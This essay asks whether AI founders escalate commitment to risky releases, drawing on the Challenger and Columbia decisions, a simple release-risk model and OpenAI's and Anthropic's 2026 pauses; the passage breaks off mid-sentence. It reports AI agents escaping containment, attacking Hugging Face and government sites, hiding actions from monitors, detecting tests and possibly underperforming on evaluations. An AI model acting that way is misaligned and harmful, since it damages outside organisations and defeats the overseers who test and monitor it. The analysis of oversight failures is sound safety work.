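Managers in escalation experiments are usually losing money on something that doesn't work, whereas an AI founder deciding on a release may have the best product her company has made. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a week in September when OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI arriving. Meanwhile, staff at AI companies warned that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

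### Whether the concept fits

In a textbook case of escalation, the person who keeps investing also bears the loss, but if a frontier AI company released a model despite warnings about its safety, much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company.

These differences weaken some explanations of escalation. A founder whose company is growing has no loss to win back, so Whyte's idea that people gamble to break even explains little about the founder's decisions. A reckless release is not by itself evidence of escalation, because a selfish company with clear judgement would also take too much risk with other people's safety.

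Other parts of the concept still apply. The founder chose the course, has spent years and billions of dollars on it, has received a warning, and is free to stop. She may want to defend her earlier decisions, protect her sense of identity or finish something that seems nearly complete. The project is also a success only by some measures. A model that sells well is still failing by the standard of OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity if its developers can't control it.

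*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, an essay based on a 2018 draft, applies escalation to the choice of design. A team that has built a powerful system and found it hard to align might keep working on it instead of switching to a safer approach. The concept probably fits best here, because the design is failing at something the team needs. (The essay calls the bias highly robust, but that overstates the evidence, since replications of Staw's experiment have had mixed results.) A release is a less obvious case, since it brings money in. It counts as escalation only if it takes the company further along a course that someone assessing it afresh would have stopped.

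The American space shuttle is a closer parallel than Concorde. It kept flying successfully while signs of danger accumulated, and the managers who approved each flight were not on board. Two accidents each killed seven people. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch.

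### Choosing tests and reading the results

Attachment to AGI could affect which tests a company runs, how it reads ambiguous results, where it sets the threshold for release, which options it considers, and who bears the burden of proof. The evidence for each of these effects comes from outside AI companies.

Developers increasingly defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that developers who write one for their own model may be trying to demonstrate its safety rather than find out whether it is safe. That aim could influence which tests they choose. For example, a company can't let a model attack a real power grid, so it gives the model a substitute task. If the substitute is harder than a real attack, a model capable of the attack may fail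 the test and look harmless.

A founder can affect safety tests without choosing them, because she sets the launch date and her staff know which result she wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on a test by luck. If staff repeat the test until they get a reassuring result, up to three attempts in all, the model will look safe 49% of the time. Staff may have a respectable reason for each repeat, such as a fault in the setup.

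Managers can also decline to collect evidence. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damaged wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers told the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images but didn't explain how to do so, and NASA never obtained any.

Even when evidence exists, people can interpret it differently. Hot gas had leaked past the shuttle's booster seals on a launch at 53°F (12°C) and on another at 75°F (24°C), so some people concluded that temperature made no difference. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the recovered boosters, pointed out that the colder launch had left much more soot. He was right that temperature mattered, but two launches were not enough to prove it.

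AI tests leave similar room for interpretation. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers such testing largely circular, because the results mean something only if the model isn't deceiving the testers. A founder can choose the most comforting explanation, that the model lacks the skill, without ignoring any data.

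Small biases can also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cybersecurity safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. Assuming the parts were independent, a company would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the whole fragment. An impartial reader who was 95% confident in each part would be only 70% confident in the whole. An attached team could raise that 70% to 95% by rating each part about four percentage points too high, which is too small an error to make any single rating look dishonest.

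### Moving the threshold and overlooking options

The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the seals. When it did, engineers judged that the design could tolerate the damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares NASA's idea of acceptable damage to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each new problem. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger.

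The shuttle's run of safe flights was weaker evidence than it seemed. On the night before the launch, Mulloy argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

An AI company that has released several models without a catastrophe can make the same mistake. Its record is even less informative than NASA's, because each new model is more capable than the ones that proved harmless. The company also has more freedom to decide what is safe enough. Aircraft software engineers can follow an established standard for how much checking a given risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent.

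Some changes to a threshold are justified, because early thresholds were partly guesses and better evidence may show that one was too strict. Changes are more suspicious when a company raises a threshold only after a model has reached it and never lowers one.

Attachment can also narrow the options. Early on the evening before the Challenger launch, staff at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, wanted to wait until at least noon the next day. They later proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. Mulloy, who could not recall his exact words, objected that NASA might then be unable to launch until April. That was a reasonable worry about a permanent rule, but they only had to decide that night whether to wait for warmer weather.

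An AI founder who asks whether to release a model or fall behind overlooks other options. Her company could give access only to vetted customers, weaken the model's dangerous ability, or delay the release by a month. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders recommends that people without a conflict of interest take part in the most important decisions about AGI. They might raise an option that the founder would rather not consider.

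### Who had to prove what before the Challenger launch

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took detailed testimony about the night of 27 January 1986. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −5°C. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would harden the rubber seals and slow them in closing the joints. One of the engineers, Boisjoly, compared using a hardened seal to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

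That evening Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly couldn't, because he lacked the data that he and a colleague had been trying to get since October.

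Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

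Before a flight, the contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not ready. Lund agreed, saying, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He did not notice the reversal until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that no one could have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the day of the accident.

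When the data are too thin to prove either side right, the side that has to prove its case will lose. A founder who asks her safety team, "Can you show me that this model is dangerous?" may therefore have in effect decided to release it already, even though the question sounds rigorous. The Columbia engineers were in an even worse position, because they had to prove that the foam strike was dangerous and managers had not let them get the images they needed to do so.

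A company that waited for absolute proof of safety would never release anything because, as Häggström points out, no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. He argues that developers should instead have to show convincingly, before a release, that the risk is small. People could still disagree about what is convincing, but a lack of evidence would count against releasing the model.

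Researchers disagree about why the burden of proof shifted in 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that she had expected to find amoral managers breaking rules but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. She introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its standards as normal. The investigators of the later accident, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, explained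 both accidents in a similar way, but their report is not independent support because Vaughan wrote that chapter.

Challenger is good evidence that a group can reverse the burden of proof without noticing. But neither explanation depends on anyone's personal attachment to the shuttle, so the case is not evidence that a founder's attachment would have the same effect.

### A simple model of the release decision

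Let B be the benefit of releasing a model now, p the chance that the release causes a disaster, and L the cost of that disaster. Let W be the net value of waiting, meaning what the company and the public would gain from a later, safer release after subtracting the cost of the delay. Releasing now is worth B − pL on average. It is better than waiting if B − pL is greater than W, or equivalently if

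p < (B − W)/L

Suppose that B is 10, W is 8 and L is 1,000, in any unit of value. An impartial decision-maker should release the model only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%. An attached founder might add a private value of 3 for achieving her goal, or give the possible loss only half the weight she should.

| How the decision-maker counts | Calculation | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
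| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartially | (10 − 8)/1,000 | 0.2% |
| Halves the loss | (10 − 8)/500 | 0.4% |
| Adds a private value of 3 | (13 − 8)/1,000 | 0.5% |
| Does both | (13 − 8)/500 | 1% |
| Counts impartially but sees no value in waiting | (10 − 0)/1,000 | 1% |

If the true chance is 0.5%, releasing is worth 5 on average and waiting is worth 8. The founder who makes both errors thinks releasing is worth 10.5, so she releases. Her choice is worth 3 less on average than waiting, though it will usually look sound afterwards.

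Her private value is less than a third of the total benefit, yet it more than doubles the acceptable risk because that limit depends on the gap in value between releasing and waiting, which is only 2. If waiting were worth just 2, the same private value would raise the limit from 0.8% to 1.1%. Attachment therefore distorts the decision most when waiting is almost as good as releasing.

Underestimating the chance of disaster by half has the same effect as halving the loss, since only their product matters. Skewed tests and generous readings of the results would lower the estimated chance. Overlooking options lowers W. In this example, a founder who forgets that she can wait makes as large an error as one who both adds a private value and halves the loss.

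The private value affects the release decision only if the founder would lose it by waiting. A founder who would be just as pleased to reach AGI a year later should add 3 to both sides of the comparison, which leaves the limit at 0.2%. Attachment would hurry her only if she cares about getting there first or fears never getting there at all. This makes attachment hard to separate from competition.

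The limit also applies to each release separately, so the total risk grows with every release. If a company makes 20 releases, each with a 0.2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4%. At 1% per release, it is 18%. Häggström makes a similar point about Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström calculates that if companies accepted that risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases.

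None of these numbers describes a real model. Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, and Häggström himself hesitates to rely on expected values that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The formula is more useful for comparing how different errors affect a release decision than for making that decision.

### When the founder is also attached to safety

A founder may care as much about safety as about AGI. She may have started her company because AI frightened her, so a disaster would destroy what she most wanted to protect. If she counts the possible loss as twice its true size, the limit in the example falls to 0.1%. If she also adds the private value of 3 for achieving AGI, the limit rises to 0.25%, close to the impartial answer, because her two attachments nearly offset each other.

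This is a serious objection to the idea that attachment makes founders reckless. Nobody has measured which attachment is stronger in any AI leader, and the pauses and delays of 2026 would be hard to explain if leaders cared only about reaching AGI.

However, as with the founder trying to cure a disease, much depends on whether she can imagine the mission succeeding without her company. If she sees her company as the only safe one, she has a reason to continue despite bad evidence, because stopping would leave AGI development to people she considers careless. Research outside AI has found that the wish to see oneself as moral increases escalation, which suggests that this attitude could do harm. One test would be whether she is relieved when a rival with better safeguards is about to reach AGI first, as she should be if her main concern is safety.

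### Other reasons to release a risky model

**Profit** could lead to the same decision. Suppose a company would earn 6 of the 10 units of benefit by releasing now, or 4 by waiting, and would pay for only 100 of the 1,000 units of damage. Its limit would be (6 − 4)/100, or 2%, which is ten times the impartial limit, even if it made no error of judgement. If profit is the explanation, the company would become more cautious when the law made it pay for more of the damage. It would also abandon AGI if a safer product would earn more, whereas an escalating founder would resist doing so.

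Fear of competitors lowers the value of waiting. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting does little to reduce the risk to the public, so that risk no longer gives the company a reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay under great uncertainty, yet the United States and China are speeding up despite acknowledging that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to move first, which can happen without anyone being attached to the project.

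If competition is the explanation, we would expect companies to slow down once they can verify that their rivals have. If the explanation is escalation, a founder would look for reasons to continue even then. The headline of the Axios article, about labs begging for someone to slow the race, fits competition better, since a person who can't let go of a project rarely asks for help stopping it. But a leader who doesn't expect a general slowdown risks little by asking for one.

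Honest disagreement may be enough to explain many decisions. Aaronson and Häggström are both academics, and neither runs an AI company, yet Aaronson would accept a risk that could appal Häggström. If AI leaders only judge the evidence differently, we should expect outsiders with nothing at stake to disagree about as widely as the leaders do. We should also expect leaders to be too cautious sometimes, and to change their minds as the evidence improves. If escalation is the cause, we should expect most errors to be on the side of too little caution, and the founder to respond less to bad news than to equally strong good news.

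**Selection** means that the people who start AGI companies were already unusually optimistic. Those who thought the risks too great mostly did something else, though a few founders started companies because they were worried. If selection is the explanation, a founder's optimism should be visible before she has spent any money and should not grow as she invests more. If escalation is the explanation, her tolerance for risk should rise with her commitment.

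Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how a similar selection can happen at each release. In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if she judges it beneficial. Even if everyone wants the common good and their errors are random, with no bias towards acting, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefit.

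Suppose an action does one unit of harm and people's estimates of its value typically miss by one unit in either direction. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. If four people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues argue that each person should therefore demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, and that this threshold should rise with the number of possible actors.

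The unilateralist's curse fits AI companies only roughly, because they read each other's research, so their errors are not independent, and because the danger of a model depends partly on who releases it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without wide consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. The curse is still a useful warning against inferring a founder's attachment to AGI from a release alone. If one company releases a model that four others would have held back, its founder may be no more attached to AGI than theirs are, and may just have made the largest error.

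The most direct way to isolate escalation would be to use Staw's comparison and show the same safety evidence to the founder and to an equally qualified person who had no part in the earlier choices. At an AI company, that person might be a new chief executive. If she owned similar shares and faced the same rivals, but held back a model that the founder would have released, profit and competition could not explain the difference. Honest disagreement could still explain it, so one such case would not be enough to show escalation.

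## What AI leaders did when safety evidence went against them

The best available evidence on whether Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are escalating their commitment is how they and their companies acted in 2026, when they had to respond in public to a good deal of bad safety news. A more direct test would replace each man with an equally qualified newcomer for a month and compare their decisions, but nobody can run it. A founder who was escalating would explain the bad news away, give up as little as possible and resume paused work with little justification. OpenAI's record looks better than that in several respects, though most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI.

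### What the leaders say about their motives

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Someone with that history knows the harm delay can do, but he may still be willing to wait. Suppose AI could save 10 million lives a year and an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.125 percentage points. Amodei expresses urgency and asks the industry to slow down in the same essay.

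In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) dated his hopes for AI in medicine to 2014 and his work on its risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. If he remembers correctly, his optimism came before the investment, which fits selection better than escalation. But he wrote this years later, in an essay defending his company's strategy, and his account can't show whether his optimism has grown since.

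He also explains why he wants Anthropic to lead. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company attracts good staff and customers, so its rivals copy its safety practices. The leading company has the most influence, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His motives are hard to infer from this, because a founder who cared mainly about safety, one who cared mainly about profit and one who couldn't let go of AGI would all want Anthropic to lead. He adds that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, which suggests he can imagine his mission making progress without Anthropic in first place.

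Altman's comments on OpenAI's slowdown in August were about the company, not his own life. He told TIME's Alex Heath, who wrote *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), that safety was "more important than any company's momentum", as quoted on the blog thezvi. He wrote on X that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

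OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of urgency. He told reporters that it came partly from the need to prepare for similar development outside the company (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). That sounds more like concern about what others will build than attachment to a project. But statements like these are easy to make, so the decisions are better evidence.

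### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI stopped and restarted work several times between July and November:

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Paused staff access to one model, then halted risky research work after an attack on another company |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run |
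| 28 August | Restarted training on its largest model |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Paused training again and held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of these pauses, which was small. Staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

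In the more serious incident that month, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not find out until a week later. It then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

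After a test result, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. Thiokol's engineers in 1986, by contrast, had to prove that the shuttle's seals would fail.

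This decision counts against escalation, but it is weaker evidence about Altman's judgement than it may seem. OpenAI's safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had published the first version of that framework in December 2023, when none of its models came close to the threshold. It may therefore have slowed development to keep an old promise. That is to the company's credit, but a founder who wanted to press on might have kept the promise too.

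On 18 August OpenAI explained the wider slowdown. It said it had used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that the largest planned run would wait until smaller runs had tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. Altman told Heath that the slowdown was because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

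OpenAI wrote that the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A founder who was only pretending to be concerned would probably have chosen a less expensive response than slowing down. But a purely commercial company might also have slowed down after its models attacked another business, if only to avoid lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the slowdown, so outsiders can't compare what it gave up with what a second incident might have cost it.

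### The restart and the release of Astra

The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model finds security flaws nobody has found yet* reports that training on the largest model restarted on 28 August after an interruption of roughly two weeks. The two-week figure may confuse the pause in reinforcement learning with the separate hold on the largest run.

The grounds for this restart are unclear. In its August account, OpenAI had named the kinds of evidence it wanted (smaller training runs, tests of the safeguards, signs of alignment) but not how much of each would be enough. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the evidence was good or the company had grown impatient, and the restart is consistent with both honest judgement and escalation.

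On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and said the company had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the release was already some weeks late because of the pause and the extra time the company had taken over safety.

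OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. The framework allows a model rated Critical to be released once adequate safeguards are in place, so a release after that rating is not suspicious in itself. Whether the safeguards were adequate is harder to judge. The Next Web pointed out that the new safeguards made the model refuse harmful requests and monitored what it did, but did not physically contain it.

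Every explanation predicts this release. Astra would earn money and keep OpenAI level with its rivals, and an impartial panel might have approved it on the same evidence. The release would have been more informative if OpenAI had said in early August which safeguard tests Astra had to pass, and then published the results, including any failures.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to block such access. Upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

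The new failure gave OpenAI a reason to demand stronger evidence about its safeguards before restarting again, though it doesn't prove that the company was wrong to restart in August.

The response to the incident was also poor. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The August rule allowed half an hour for the most serious alerts.

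A technical fault and a slow response are enough to explain the delay, and nothing suggests that anyone kept the run going because they couldn't bear to lose it. The episode mainly shows that a company can sincerely adopt a stopping rule and still fail to stop on time.

OpenAI announced the second pause several days later, within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites over the summer. It paused training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also expected that it would have to pause again as AI developed.

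Confidence is a weak condition for restarting, because an attached founder can become confident on very little evidence. TechSpot gives a more reassuring account of OpenAI's plan, in which the company would first validate its fixes and then do more adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to defeat its own defences).

OpenAI appears to have followed that plan. Teams of its AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's exercise was able to reveal failures, unlike the demonstrations of the Theranos device, which Holmes had arranged so that they could not fail.

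It is harder to know whether the fixes were enough. The restart was reasonable if the agents found most of the flaws, but the number they found doesn't show how many they missed. Reuters also reported that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one vulnerability to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

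The pause lasted about a week, which is a short time to find out why a safeguard failed, repair it and test the repair, though it may have been enough for a narrow fault. OpenAI had called for safety documentation on 28 September and restarted three days later. If it had published that documentation for its own restart, others could have judged the decision.

### The abandoned run

The September pause also led to the decision least consistent with escalation of commitment. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved and would instead start a new run with further improvements to alignment.

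In a hypothetical case, a company has spent $60 million of its $100 million budget for a training run. Finishing would cost another $40 million and starting again would cost $100 million, so starting again makes sense only if the new model would be worth at least $60 million more than the old one. That $60 million equals the amount already spent, but it matters only because the company would have to spend it again.

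By starting again, OpenAI in effect decided that a model it could trust more was worth repeating the work. A manager who hated waste would have tried to repair the old model. OpenAI did the opposite of most participants who answered Arkes and Blumer's radar-plane question, who wanted to finish a plane that nobody would buy.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the run had cost. Dropping a research run that was a few days old would take little self-control. If the new run reused the early stages of training, which are often expensive, much of the investment would survive. A model that had already got round its restrictions may also have been worth so little that almost anyone would have given it up.

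Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI gave up only one run and kept the programme. Kakarika and colleagues' model would predict that of a founder obsessed with inventing, but a sensible company would also start a new run if it thought the problem could be solved. OpenAI's behaviour could distinguish between these explanations only if the company faced evidence that a new run would not solve the problem.

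### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

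The researchers' influence is the most encouraging part. OpenAI publicly sided with the researchers who brought bad news, whereas Holmes had launched despite her scientists' concerns. Outsiders don't know how the argument went, whether Altman needed persuading, or how many earlier warnings he had rejected.

Delaying the next version was also fairly cheap for OpenAI, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model that had been on sale for less than four weeks. The timing also made caution attractive. The next day, OpenAI was due to hold its annual developer conference, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump while their companies faced pressure over how people could abuse their models.

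In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work.

On these results, OpenAI doesn't seem to have lowered its standard much below that of the model already on sale. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* that, according to the system card, the safety document for the release, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse with customers. Without knowing which results had held GPT-6.1 Astra back, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its successor had to pass the same tests.

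The delay and the later release look more like honest judgement under public pressure than escalation. A founder rushing towards AGI would have had an easy excuse to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which by Jain's account had only narrowly missed the bar.

### What the public learned late

This record is biased because OpenAI decides when to disclose much of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reported that, while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, the company kept quiet for weeks about another incident involving its agents. TechSpot described a June breach of an Australian government website that the authorities there did not hear about until September.

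OpenAI's broad review of its models' activity was still finding cases in the autumn, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the delay therefore occurred because OpenAI did not yet know about the cases. Lawyers may also have caused some of it, since companies often say little during an investigation. The delay would also be consistent with a wish to avoid embarrassing news, or with ordinary concern for the company's reputation, which hired executives share with founders.

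The late disclosures weaken the case that OpenAI showed restraint. A pause is easy to announce and makes a company look responsible, but a decision to continue despite a warning may never become public. If OpenAI's leaders had dismissed ten warnings for each one they acted on, the public record could look much the same.

### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had recently disclosed that its own agents had hacked three organisations during testing.

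OpenAI and Anthropic acted differently, although founders run both companies and both have spent years pursuing advanced AI. Attachment to that goal alone therefore probably did not settle their decisions. OpenAI had suffered the worse incident and had a model that might be at its Critical level, which suggests that evidence and written rules mattered. Anthropic may also have been less willing to accept bad news, since its own staff and leaders judged whether its safeguards were adequate.

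By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what badly aligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

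Changing course because of a competitor's accident is the opposite of what escalation of commitment predicts. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them, although he could easily have treated it as OpenAI's problem.

But Anthropic's actions changed less than its chief executive's writing did. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step Anthropic took alone at that point was to give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. The rest of his plan relied on other companies and governments, and he hoped it would preserve developers' commercial advantage and the American lead.

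That fits fear of competition best. Amodei apparently thinks that Anthropic would achieve little by slowing down on its own, and that others would slow down if they had to. In November he proposed laws that would include speed limits on the use of AI to improve itself. Such laws would also bind Anthropic, so it would have to make sacrifices if they passed. TechSpot reported that even his call for a slowdown, which Altman backed, had helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

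A sceptic could reply that Amodei's concern about safety comes second to Anthropic's commercial aims. An industry-wide slowdown preserves the leader's advantage, and rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep out smaller rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The record of what it gave up would be better evidence than his word. Neither the sceptic's argument nor Amodei's depends on escalation of commitment by a founder.

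The statement most relevant to escalation is in the November essay. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It is unusual for a chief executive to write this, though the statement does not specify what would change his mind.

Safety incidents can't easily persuade a founder that safe AI is impossible. Each one shows only that somebody has not yet built AI safely, and a founder who believes it can be done can always conclude that the next attempt needs more care. Suppose Amodei is 90% sure that safe AI is possible, and thinks an incident like the Hugging Face attack would be twice as likely if it weren't. Four independent incidents should then lower his confidence to 36%. If he thinks such incidents would be only 1.2 times as likely, four of them should lower it only to 81%. Nobody can measure the right ratio,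 so a founder who wants to continue can choose the lower one without being obviously unreasonable.

Impossibility is also the wrong test, because safe AI may be possible in principle while a particular company may be unable to build it in the time it has. A more useful promise would name a result that could occur soon. For instance, Anthropic could promise to stop training larger models if two models in a row showed the same dangerous behaviour after it thought it had fixed the problem. Amodei's promise may be sincere, but as it stands it resembles Geoffrey Rippon's position on Concorde in 1970, because Amodei could always say that it is too early to judge.

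### Stock market listings

According to Axios, both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings when they diverged in August. A listing raises money for computing power and lets staff and early investors sell shares. It also means more people will notice if a release is delayed.

A company that goes public during a safety crisis may be putting profit first, or it may want the money for safety work and for keeping up with less careful rivals. Putting off a listing is just as ambiguous, since the company may be protecting safety decisions from impatient shareholders or waiting for a better price.

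For escalation, how much control a founder keeps matters more than when he takes the company public. If he keeps enough votes to overrule everyone else, he has raised money without accepting any check on his judgement. Giving up votes makes it easier for others to stop him, so a founder who couldn't bear to lose the project would be reluctant to do it.

### What staff feared in November

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

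These employees are the closest equivalent to the experiments' impartial comparison group. They have seen much of the same evidence as their leaders and face the same competitors, and many probably own shares, but most did not choose the company's course. If they consistently judge the risks to be greater than Altman and Amodei do, neither profit nor competition easily explains the difference.

The report doesn't establish that they do. Frightened employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones, and "many" could mean a small share of a large workforce. Employees also aren't newcomers, since they chose to join and may have spent years on the same project. The leaders may agree with them, because the models in question were still unreleased. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

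Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. A founder who can't give up on AGI might find it fairly easy to withhold a product, since his researchers could still use the model to build the next one. It would be harder for him to stop training or internal use for as long as the problem lasted. The longest training pause OpenAI described in 2026 was the two-week one in August, although it also held back its largest planned run for a time.

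## What reduces escalation in experiments and real projects

Asking people to think harder about a failing project does little to stop them investing in it. Bringing in a new decision-maker, or setting the criteria for stopping before the results arrive, has worked better. A good deal of escalation remains even then, and one well-known piece of advice failed when other researchers retested it.

### Six techniques compared

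Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies directly. Participants made an investment, saw bad results and then decided how much more to put in. Different groups received different instructions, which Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise:
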